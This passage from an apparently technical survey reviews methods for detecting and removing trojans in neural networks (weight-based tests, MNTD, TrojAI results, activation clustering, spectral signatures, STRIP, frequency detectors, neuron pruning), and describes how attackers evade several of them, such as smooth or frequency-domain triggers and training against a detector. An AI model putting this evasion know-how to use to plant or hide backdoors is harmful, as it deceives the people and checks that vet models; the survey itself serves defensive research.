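*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) introduced a test that needs no images and very little computation. It uses only the last layer, which gives each class $i$ a score $W_i z$, where $z$ is a list of features and $W_i$ is the row of weights for that class. The test averages each row and checks whether one average is far above the others.

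The target's average should be high because of how training changes a row. For one picture, a step of gradient descent on the usual classification loss is

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the class on the picture's label and 0 for every other class, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The difference $y_i - \hat{y}_i$ is positive only for the class on the label, and in most image classifiers the features in $z$ can't be negative, so each picture raises the weights of its labelled class and lowers those of the others. In training without an attack, only pictures of a class raise the weights in that class's row. If an attacker stamps pictures of every class and labels them all as the target, they all raise the weights in the target's row.

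Suppose the third of three classes is the target. A stamped picture from the first class has features of 3 and 5, and the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With a step size of 0.01, the third row gains 0.03 and 0.05, so its average rises by 0.04. The first row's average falls by 0.036 and the second row's by 0.004. The three changes add up to 0 because the labels and the probabilities each add up to 1.

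The argument also applies to TrojanNN. The attacker stamps a copy of each class's substitute picture and labels it as the target, so just over half of the retraining pictures have the target's label. Liu and colleagues' diagram of the attack is consistent with the argument, as the average of the four weights into the target rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

To decide whether the highest average is too high, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample. If $w_1$ is the largest row average, $w_2$ the second largest and $w_C$ the smallest, then

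$$Q = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{w_1 - w_C}$$

Averages of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 (in thousandths) give a Q of 17/20, or 0.85. If the last class had started 19 lower and gained the same amount, its average would have ended at 11. The two highest averages would then be 13 and 12, Q would be 0.33, and the highest average would belong to a class nobody attacked. Published tables convert Q into a confidence level. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

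The derivation assumes one target class and a trigger that works on pictures of every class. Two of the variants that Li and colleagues used to get past Neural Cleanse violate these assumptions. One uses a trigger that works only on class 4, which adds just that class's features to the target's row. The other uses a separate trigger for each class, which raises every row. Their ordinary l2 and l0 attacks, with one target and a trigger that works on all classes, should leave the trace, but Fields and colleagues didn't test them.

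### Five TrojanNN networks

Fields and colleagues did test networks that the inventors of TrojanNN had released. The target was class 0 each time.

| Network | Version of the attack | Average weight of the target's row |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Square trigger | Clear outlier |
| Faces | Watermark trigger | Clear outlier |
| Speech | Anchor in the fourth convolutional layer | Clear outlier |
| Speech | Anchor in the first fully connected layer | Clear outlier, with almost twice the rise |
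| Age | Not specified | Higher than before, but not an outlier |

Four out of five is good evidence, even from so few networks, because the attackers built the networks with their own method and the test needs no training examples. In the speech networks, the averages of all the other classes fell, as the cancellation in the formula suggests.

The difference between the two speech networks comes from which layer the attacker chose. TrojanNN leaves every layer before the anchor neuron unchanged. According to Fields and colleagues, choosing a later layer therefore preserves more of the original input's features when the trigger is present, and these features accumulate in the target's row. Another, simpler reason may be that attacking a convolutional layer leaves more layers to retrain, so the last one doesn't have to change as much. Either way, the face networks are favourable cases for the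 test because their anchor neuron is in a fully connected layer.

The detector missed the age network because the target's row started with an unusually low average and the attack didn't raise it enough. The paper's introduction claims 100% detection on commonly used datasets, but that figure can't include this network.

These tests included too few clean networks to provide a false-positive rate. The published rates come from 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks made for the TrojAI competition. The trojaned ones had learned their triggers from poisoned data. For triggers shaped like coloured polygons, a Q threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

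The results for photo-filter triggers are less clear because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% of trojaned networks and flagged 9% of clean ones. In the table, flagging 9% of clean networks means missing 16.3% of trojaned ones, and missing only 4.7% means flagging 44.6% of clean ones. The table is more plausible, since Fields and colleagues also remark that more of the filter networks had low Q scores. They picked all these thresholds using the same networks they then scored, so the error rates on new networks would probably be higher. The thresholds may also be wrong for a face network with 2,622 classes, because the typical gap between the two highest averages depends on the number of classes.

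On road signs, Q separated 40 trojaned networks from 20 clean ones without a mistake. The trace appeared whether the target class had 210 training pictures or 2,250, so having more examples than the other classes can't alone explain it. Poisoning a larger share of the data tended to raise Q, so a stronger trojan is usually easier to find.

An attacker who knows about the test can penalise the gap between the target's average and the overall average. In road-sign networks, this hid the outlier but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the ASR from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left many of the target's weights at nearly the same small negative value. Fields and colleagues consider this pattern easy to spot by eye, but an attacker could presumably penalise it too, or offset the average less obviously when writing the weights by hand.

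### Learning from shadow models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), introduced in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), learns from example networks instead of relying on theory. The defender trains thousands of shadow models, some clean and some trojaned, for the same task as the suspect network. Another network, the meta-classifier, then learns to tell the two kinds apart. The meta-classifier uses only a network's outputs on a few chosen inputs, so the defender can also check a network that is available only through an online service.

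The trojaned shadow models come from data poisoning with randomly drawn triggers. For a mask $m$, a pattern $t$ and a transparency $\alpha$, the stamped picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

A small mask with $\alpha = 0$ gives a BadNets patch, and a mask over the whole picture with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives a faint overlay. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a trigger, a target class and a share of pictures to poison, and train a network on the result. Repeat this for 2,048 trojaned networks, and train 2,048 clean ones with different random starts.
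2. Create ten inputs of random noise, called queries, feed them to every shadow model, and join each model's outputs into one list. With ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
3. Train the meta-classifier on these lists. At the same time, adjust the queries by gradient descent to make the lists easier to classify.
4. Feed the finished queries to the suspect network and give its list to the meta-classifier.

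The third step adjusts inputs much as input inversion does, but to bring out a difference between two groups of networks rather than to excite a neuron. The shadow models can be inaccurate. In the tests, the defender had only 2% of the original training data, and the clean shadow models for CIFAR-10 were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean networks under examination.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on two attacks that were in its training set and two that were not. Their "parameter attack" is TrojanNN. In the "latent attack", the trojan stays inactive until a user adapts the network to a new task. The table gives the AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

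| Attack | In MNTD's training set | MNTD, MNIST | MNTD, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, MNIST | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, patch | Yes | 0.998 | 0.920 | 0.924 | 0.537 |
| Poisoning, faint overlay | Yes | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.899 | 0.572 |
| Parameter attack | No | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.5 or less | 0.531 |
| Latent attack | No | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.838 |

MNTD did at least as well on the parameter attack as on the poisoning attacks it had trained on. This is the most direct evidence so far that a learned detector can recognise a trojan made by an unfamiliar process. However, the meta-classifier may have responded partly to retraining, because the attacker had retrained the trojaned networks on computed pictures, while the clean networks had only ordinary training. Testing clean networks retrained on the same kind of pictures, without triggers, would settle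 this, but none appear in the description of the clean networks.

One result counts against that explanation. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of MNTD on clean networks alone, to flag any network that looked different. It did no better than guessing on the parameter attack, so checking for differences from clean networks was evidently not enough to detect these trojans. Training on examples of other trojans helped, even though they came from a different kind of attack.

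The low scores for Neural Cleanse are harder to interpret, because it had flagged the right target in both of the original TrojanNN face networks, and here it also performed close to chance on ordinary patches in CIFAR-10. These networks or the way the researchers ran the detector, rather than the parameter attack, may explain the low scores.

MNTD was trained on patches of at most 5 by 5 pixels, but it also detected larger triggers in five new shapes, including an apple and a watermark, with an AUC of 0.967 to 0.999 on MNIST and 0.894 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10. These triggers had random pixel values and were implanted through poisoned data, so they share only their outlines with TrojanNN's triggers. When the trigger shifted each picture to the next class instead of a single target class, the AUC was above 0.98 on both datasets.

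The meta-classifier did worse on architectures it had not seen in training. Xu and colleagues took six network architectures for distinguishing cats from dogs, trained the meta-classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each test used only 16 trojaned and 16 clean networks. Xu and colleagues expect that more shadow models would improve the results.

Preparing MNTD for MNIST took about 14 hours, and it then took less than 3 milliseconds to check each network. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation and took 57 seconds per network, so MNTD saves time only if someone checks more than about 860 networks for the same task. MNTD therefore suits a website that hosts models better than a person who has downloaded one. For a 38-layer face network, training even a few hundred shadow models could take too much computation to be practical.

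An attacker who has the meta-classifier and its queries can add the meta-classifier's output to the trojaned model's training objective. Models trained this way always evaded the basic version of MNTD. In response, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random weights, keep them fixed and train only the queries. The attacker then has to train against a different random meta-classifier from the defender's. Against such an attacker, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.97 in nine tests on pictures, speech, electricity use and film reviews.

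### A government supply of trojaned networks

The TrojAI programme produced labelled networks on a much larger scale. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), the organisers trained 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned. The networks range from malware detectors with a few layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Of the total, 6,790 are image classifiers.

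The programme worked in rounds, each with its own task. NIST published a set of labelled training networks and kept the test networks secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran on isolated machines so that teams couldn't inspect the test networks. Teams could still submit repeatedly and gradually tune a detector to the test set. NIST held back a further set of networks to measure such tuning.

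The organisers planted trojans in the image classifiers using the BadNets method, so training a detector on these networks gives it no examples of trojans made with the TrojanNN method.

### Separating weights with logistic regression

One of the simplest methods to do well in TrojAI treats every weight of a network as a feature. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, estimate the probability that a network is trojaned with logistic regression:

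$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u \cdot \theta + b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the network's weights, and the coefficients $u$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to labelled networks. All the networks must have the same architecture, apart from a few layers that the method can leave out.

A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and defenders may have only a hundred networks to learn from, so they have to discard most of the weights. Huster and colleagues first fit a separate logistic regression to each tensor, a block in which the network stores its weights, and keep the 25 tensors whose regressions best classify networks left out of the fitting. From these tensors they keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with an AUC of 0.8, because it tends to be lower in trojaned networks as consistently as the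 other tends to be higher.

Two further steps make the networks comparable. If they all began as copies of one public network, the defender subtracts that network's weights, which leaves only what later training changed. The defender also rescales each tensor by its standard deviation.

When networks are trained from random weights, the hundredth weight of one has no particular relation to the hundredth weight of another. This is because two neurons in a layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the network's answers. Huster and colleagues solve this problem by sorting the values within each tensor. The lists (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9), so the first entry is always the smallest weight and the last is always the largest. Sorting discards the information about which neurons each weight connects.

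The table compares the AUC with and without sorting. The first four rows are from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, and the others are from a TrojAI round.

| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
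| TrojAI, MobileNet | Public network | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Public network | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Public network | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting clearly helps when the networks started from random weights, but it hurts when they started from the same weights, probably because their neurons are already aligned and a weight's position is informative.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. In one TrojAI language round, each classifier had only about 23 such networks, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding networks from the test set brought the average AUC to 0.77.

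Huster and colleagues also tested whether the method recognises a trigger it was not trained on. They trained 400 networks on small pictures of clothing, using either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. A classifier fitted to the watermark networks had an AUC of 0.83 or 0.97 on the checkerboard networks, depending on the architecture. In the other direction, the AUC was 1.00 and 0.99. These scores were all obtained with sorting, and without it they were close to guessing. The results are encouraging for defenders who don't know the trigger, but in both groups the network learned its trigger while training from scratch.

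The method can do little better than chance when the test networks differ from the training networks in more than their triggers. This happened in TrojAI's round 13, on object detection networks, where the AUC was 0.52.

Huster and colleagues report no test on a finished network that an attacker later altered. If the defender had the original network and subtracted its weights, the difference would be exactly zero in every layer before TrojanNN's anchor neuron. The classifier would have no signal to use if the 25 tensors it had selected using a different kind of trojan were all in those early layers, but it might do well if they were in the last layers.

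### Scores and limits across the TrojAI rounds

Another TrojAI team computed simple statistics for each tensor, such as the mean, the largest value and several norms, and fed them to standard classifiers. The table compares the AUC of this method with that of the unsorted linear method and of the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear method | Best competing entry |
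|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Not given | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | Not given | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware | 0.99 | Not given | Not given |
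| 18, malware | 0.72 | Not given | Not given |

Both methods were usually accurate when the test networks resembled the training networks. The only entry to exceed 0.8 in round 13 used trigger reconstruction. Reese and colleagues write that reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew.

The reason the weight statistics work is not well understood. Huster and colleagues found that the average norm of the weights in round 11 was no better than guessing at identifying trojaned networks, although one might expect these networks to have larger weights because a small trigger must have a strong effect. A classifier that used the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms evidently contain some information about the trojan. Without an explanation, though, there is little reason to expect the same pattern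 after a different attack. The last-layer test has a derivation, which makes it easier to predict which attacks it will miss.

The weight statistics also became less accurate as networks got larger, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network has spare capacity in which many small changes can add up to a strong trojan, whereas a small one needs larger, more conspicuous changes. They advise caution about this result because larger networks also yield more statistics and so require more training examples. A face network that uses most of its capacity to distinguish thousands of people might be easier to check than an equally large network with a simple task.

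Reese and colleagues found trojans significantly easier to detect when the organisers had planted them in copies of one public network than when the networks were trained from scratch. The public network's weights gave the detectors a reference. Such a reference should help against TrojanNN if the defender knows which public network the attacker started from, but a defender who has the original could use it instead of the suspect copy.

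Weaker trojans hurt some detectors much more than others. In round 15, the organisers ran all the submitted detectors, not only those that use weights, on networks whose trojans worked much less reliably than the ones in the official test. The AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In a later round with larger language models, they ran the four best detectors, all of which had been perfect on the official test, on 12 such networks. The worst of the four fell to roughly the level of guessing.

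The final report also describes ways to plant a trojan in a language model by editing its weights directly, in one case with only 15 clean examples and their altered counterparts. The report doesn't give separate weight-analysis scores for these trojans, so we can't tell from it whether a classifier trained on poisoned networks would recognise one.

Even when these methods correctly flag a network, they give the defender only a probability that it has a trojan. Trigger reconstruction gives the defender a pattern to stamp on pictures and test, which is much better evidence when a supplier disputes the result. Reese and colleagues propose a quick check of the weights to pick out suspicious networks, followed by a search for the trigger to confirm them.

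## Detectors that look for triggers in the inputs

A defender can also examine pictures instead of the network, either by searching the training set for examples stamped with the trigger or by screening each new picture while the network is in use. Only screening can work if the attacker altered a finished network.

### Searching a training set

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a poisoned network gives stamped and ordinary pictures the same label for different reasons. An ordinary speed-limit sign has the features of a speed-limit sign, while a stamped stop sign has those of a stop sign plus the trigger. Their method has four steps:

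1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations in the last hidden layer for every training picture, and group them by label.
3. Reduce each picture's activations to about ten numbers, and split each group into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the clustering method always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. In the most reliable test, the defender retrains the network without one cluster and has it classify the pictures left out. If the network assigns more of them to some other class than to their own label, the cluster is probably poisoned. In the test on the poisoned cluster for digit 0, the network assigned 90% of the pictures to the digit they really showed and 1% to their label. With 10% of each class poisoned, Chen and colleagues sorted 99.97% of the MNIST pictures correctly by clustering activations,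 and 58.6% by clustering raw pixels.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of clusters. For each label, they take the list of activations $r_i$ for every picture, subtract the average $\bar{r}$, and find the direction $v$ along which the lists vary most. Each picture gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

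Suppose that along this direction 95 clean pictures lie at 0 and five poisoned ones at 20. The average is 1, so each clean picture scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 361. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrains.

Tran and colleagues prove that the direction $v$ separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The averages must be about 11$\sigma$ apart when 5% of the pictures are poisoned and about 24$\sigma$ apart when 1% are, so the condition is harder to meet when the attacker stamps fewer pictures. In their CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet, they added 500 stamped pictures to a class of 5,000, and the method removed all but at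 most seven of them.

An attacker can avoid the separation that this method needs. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned pictures have features close to those of the target class. The spectral test flagged 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones.

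### When there is no poisoned training set

Both methods assume that the user trains the network. Chen and colleagues explicitly rule out an attacker who can manipulate the training process or the final model, as a TrojanNN attacker does. Even if a defender obtained the original company's training set, a search would correctly find it clean. The l2 and l0 attackers stamp real training pictures, but they retrain the network themselves and can withhold those pictures. For this reason, *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a software collection for testing attacks and defences, leaves out methods that clean a poisoned training set.

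Detectors that look for triggers in the inputs still use activation clustering and spectral signatures, but apply them to new images while the network is in use. They therefore don't need a poisoned training set, but they work only if the trigger makes an image's activations differ from those of ordinary images.

Some computed triggers may not do this. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes triggers found in networks that nobody had tampered with. Activation clustering on validation pictures could not tell sets with triggered pictures from clean sets, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious. In this attack, the attacker only computes a trigger. TrojanNN also retrains the network, which should make the trigger's effect on later layers easier to see.

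### Blending pictures together

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers by exploiting their reliability. It blends a new picture with many clean ones and checks whether the network's predictions change. Blending a handwritten 8 with other digits usually changes the prediction, but if the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the network keeps predicting 7.

STRIP measures this with entropy, which is 0 when the network is certain of one class and 1 when it divides the probability equally between two. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th of $N$ blended pictures, the score is

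$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A low score indicates a trigger. The formula doesn't quite match the idea behind the method, because it averages the uncertainty within each answer and doesn't measure whether the answers agree. A network that confidently answered 3 for one blend and 5 for the next would also score 0. In practice, blending a clean picture usually makes the network less certain as well.

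The defender can set the threshold from clean pictures alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean pictures had an average score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 1% of clean pictures fall below $0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30$, or 0.27. With thresholds set this way, Gao and colleagues missed no triggered pictures in four of five tests on digits, photographs and road signs. In the fifth, with a small square on digits, they missed 1.85%, although they write that the miss rate is below 1% in every case.

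With ten blends per picture, screening added about 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the network needed for one road sign.

### STRIP and the TrojanNN trigger

Gao and colleagues took some of their trigger images from earlier work, including the TrojanNN paper, but planted them by poisoning the training data. They therefore tested STRIP on borrowed triggers but not on TrojanNN's method of planting them. The planting method matters more for STRIP than for a detector that examines only the image, because STRIP relies on the network's response.

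Blending two pictures equally makes the trigger half transparent. In the original TrojanNN face network, a trigger with 50% transparency worked on only 59.2% of familiar faces, even though the attacker had prepared the network for it. Much fainter triggers worked in networks trained on poisoned data. Gao and colleagues made one trigger 90% transparent before blending, and STRIP still missed only 0.1% of the pictures that carried it. These results suggest that STRIP would miss more triggers in a network altered by the published TrojanNN method than in a poisoned one, but confirming this would require a test on such a network.

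STRIP handles some cases that defeat Neural Cleanse. With a trigger for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its worst miss rate was 0.1%, so it should work on Li and colleagues' road-sign network with a trigger for every class. Their trigger that works only on class 4 is harder for STRIP to detect, because blending in a picture of another class can stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger restricted to seven of the ten classes and concluded that STRIP is not effective against this type. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) also reports that STRIP has very high miss rates for the input-aware attack and WaNet, whose pixel changes differ from picture to picture.

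An attacker can also train the network to defeat the score. Gao and colleagues blended stamped pictures with others, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training set. Clean and triggered pictures then had similar scores, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But the scores of clean pictures rose above 3, which a defender could notice. Costales and colleagues avoided this by keeping the scores close to those of the network before retraining.

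### Traces in a picture's frequencies

Zeng and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, ignore the network and look for traces of the trigger in the picture itself. They convert each picture with the discrete cosine transform, which describes it as a sum of waves:

$$D_{k,l} = w_k w_l \sum_{x}\sum_{y} g_{x,y}\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\Big(x+\frac{1}{2}\Big)k\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\Big(y+\frac{1}{2}\Big)l\right]$$

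Here $g_{x,y}$ is the brightness of the pixel at position $(x,y)$ in a picture of $N_1$ by $N_2$ pixels, and $w_k$ and $w_l$ are scaling factors. $D_{k,l}$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ in one direction and $l$ in the other. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies correspond to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels.

A row of four pixels can show the effect of a trigger. With the usual scaling, a smooth row of 10, 20, 30 and 40 has wave strengths of 50, −22.3, 0 and −1.6, from the lowest frequency to the highest. Brightening the last pixel by 40 adds 20, −26.1, 20 and −10.8 to these strengths, which makes the highest frequency almost eight times as strong. Brightening all four pixels by 10 would change only the strength of the lowest frequency.

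Ordinary photographs resemble the smooth row, because their colours mostly change gradually. A patch adds sharp edges, and a watermark also creates abrupt changes because it has little relation to the pixels around it. The l2 trigger is spread over the whole picture, but Zeng and colleagues found that it consists of high-frequency noise. This is unsurprising, since the search starts from random noise and penalises the trigger's total energy but not its roughness.

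### Training on generic damage

Zeng and colleagues train a classifier to tell clean pictures from damaged ones by their frequencies. They damage pictures by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint copy of another picture. The training set contains none of the triggers used in the test. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that the classifier detected, and the result for a similar detector trained on pixels.

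| Trigger | CIFAR-10, frequencies | CIFAR-10, pixels | GTSRB, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.50% | 1.38% | 92.55% |
| Trojan-WM | 99.99% | 72.19% | 100% |
| Trojan-SQ | 99.82% | 12.59% | 99.94% |
| l2-inv | 99.99% | 56.46% | 100% |
| l0-inv | 100% | 0% | 99.94% |

The triggers computed from a network were easier to detect than the BadNets patch, the opposite of what their inventors intended. One likely reason is that the BadNets trigger is a plain white square, which has sharp changes only at its edges and may barely show on a bright background, while the TrojanNN square also has sharp changes inside it. The transform is reversible, so it adds no information beyond what the pixels already contain, but it evidently makes the traces much easier for a classifier to learn.

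The l0-inv result is less secure than the others. Zeng and colleagues tried eight detector designs on CIFAR-10, six of which appear here.

| Detector | BadNets | Trojan-WM | l2-inv | l0-inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| One hidden layer | 21.9% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 23.5% |
| Three convolutional layers, up to 64 filters | 71.7% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 14.6% |
| Three convolutional layers, up to 128 filters | 75.4% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 97.8% |
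| Five convolutional layers | 77.3% | 99.97% | 99.96% | 82.6% |
| Six convolutional layers | 90.5% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |

Every design detected the watermark and the l2 trigger, but the detection rate for the l0 trigger rose and fell as the detector grew. Zeng and colleagues chose the six-layer design because it did well on all the triggers, so the test triggers influenced the choice of detector, even though it was not trained on them. A different l0 trigger might well go undetected more often.

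### False alarms on unfamiliar pictures

Because half of each test set was clean, the rate of false alarms follows from the overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy for l2-inv was 98.85%, so the detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean pictures. If one picture in 10,000 carried a trigger, the detector would raise about 230 false alarms for every real one. On road signs, it flagged about 12% of clean pictures.

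When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to road signs without further training, its accuracy fell to about 68%. It still caught at least 99.6% of the pictures with the five triggers in the first table, but it wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean signs. The detector had apparently learned the frequencies typical of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, and road signs have different ones.

Further training on 100 clean road signs and 100 damaged copies raised the accuracy to about 91% for the four computed triggers. The detector still found more than 99.9% of them, but about 17% of clean signs caused false alarms. The extra training also lowered detection of the Blend trigger, a faint cartoon mixed into the whole picture, from 96.2% to 45.7%. A user who downloads a network can probably collect 100 clean pictures, but may find so many false alarms hard to tolerate.

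### Triggers without high frequencies

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to evade their own detector. Triggers made by just smoothing random patterns and photographs did not work well. On CIFAR-10, their average attack success rate was 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

Their better method smooths the trigger while computing it. The search resembles input inversion on a clean network, but it uses the network's output instead of an internal neuron. For each picture, the attacker computes a change $\delta$ that pushes it toward the target class, and updates the trigger $r$:

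$$r \leftarrow r + \delta * g$$

The filter $g$ replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values. For example, a filter that averages each value with the two beside it would turn 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 into 0, 3, 3, 3, 0. The attacker then checks which class most of the misclassified pictures fall into, makes that class the target, and repeats the process until the trigger works on enough pictures.

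When 10% of the training pictures were stamped with the smooth trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 97.3% and clean accuracy was 84.5%. On road signs, the ASR was 97.9%, and the detector caught only 55.3% of the triggered pictures. After Zeng and colleagues trained the detector further on pictures with the smooth trigger, it caught 85.5%, and rejecting the flagged pictures reduced the ASR to 13.3%.

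This recovery depended on having the trigger in advance. On CIFAR-10, training on one smoothed pattern did not help the detector find the computed smooth trigger, although after training on the computed trigger it found an average of 89.4% of simpler smoothed patterns. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders train on the strongest smooth triggers they can make, but an attacker may be able to make a stronger one.

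They also tested the smooth trigger on MNTD, the detector that learns from shadow models, and report an AUC of only 0.078, strangely far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. MNTD consistently rated clean networks as more suspicious than trojaned ones, so reversing its answers would have given an AUC of 0.92. Adding smooth triggers to its training raised the AUC to 0.694.

An attacker could add the same filter to the searches in TrojanNN and the l2 attack, but would then have fewer patterns to choose from. The l0 attack is harder to adapt because smoothing the trigger to hide its frequencies spreads each isolated pixel over its neighbours, which increases the number of changed pixels and so raises the l0 penalty.

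### Choosing frequencies that the network notices

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, choose the trigger's frequencies by testing a clean network. For each frequency, they add a faint wave to a batch of pictures and measure how many mistakes the network makes. The trigger sets only the most disruptive frequencies to fixed values. The resulting change to the pixels depends on the picture, so Neural Cleanse has no fixed patch to find.

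The attack still requires poisoned training data, but very little of it. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, a ResNet-18 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4% and no loss of clean accuracy. With 0.1% altered, the ASR was only 1.5%. On ImageNet, the trigger had an LPIPS of 0.0006, compared with 0.0149 for BadNets (lower is less visible). Hammoud and Ghanem report that the attack evades Neural Cleanse and pruning, and propose two defences that alter the frequencies of each incoming image. A frequency detector might still find the trigger, because its frequencies depend on the network and may include high ones.

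### Input detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors still focus on poisoned data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), designed for training shared among several participants, applies spectral signatures to each participant's dataset. It therefore has the same limitation as the 2018 method when someone has altered a finished network.

*TED++* (2025) can screen pictures while a network is in use. It checks activations layer by layer and needs as few as two clean pictures per class. Its design assumes that the attacker only poisoned the training data. TrojanNN instead retrains the layers after the anchor neuron, so any unusual activations before that neuron would come from the trigger's appearance alone. The retrained layers therefore seem a better place to apply this kind of detector.

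## Removing the trojan without first identifying it

Every kind of detector described so far misses some trojans, and many raise false alarms. A defender who doesn't trust any of them can repair every downloaded network, changing its weights so that a trigger would no longer work. Repairing a network with Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect or TABOR removes only the triggers that the detector has found. Three later methods work without finding the trigger first and need only a few clean pictures.

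Repair usually lowers clean accuracy, so a defender who repairs every network will usually make the clean ones less accurate too. If one network in 100 has a trojan and repair lowers accuracy by three percentage points, the other 99 will each make 300 more mistakes per 10,000 pictures for no benefit. The defender can measure the lost accuracy but not the benefit of repair, because measuring the attack success rate (ASR) requires the trigger. The losses reported below all come from trojaned networks, so clean networks might lose more or less accuracy.

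### Pruning the most sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, start from the idea that a trojan's neurons are nearly silent on clean pictures but easy to wake. Their method, ANP, slightly rescales each neuron's weights and bias:

$$a = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w \cdot z + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

Here $z$ holds the values from the previous layer, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ can each take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Suppose that on a clean picture $w \cdot z$ is 2 and the bias is −2, so the neuron's output is 0. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the output can rise to $2.8 - 1.2 = 1.6$ without any trigger.

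Wu and Wang searched for the rescaling that caused the most mistakes in each of three CIFAR-10 networks, one clean and two trojaned. The trojaned networks made more mistakes for the same $\epsilon$, and most of these mistakes assigned inputs to the target class.

ANP gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\alpha\,L(m \circ w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi}\, L\big((m+\delta)\circ w,\, (1+\xi)\circ b\big)$$

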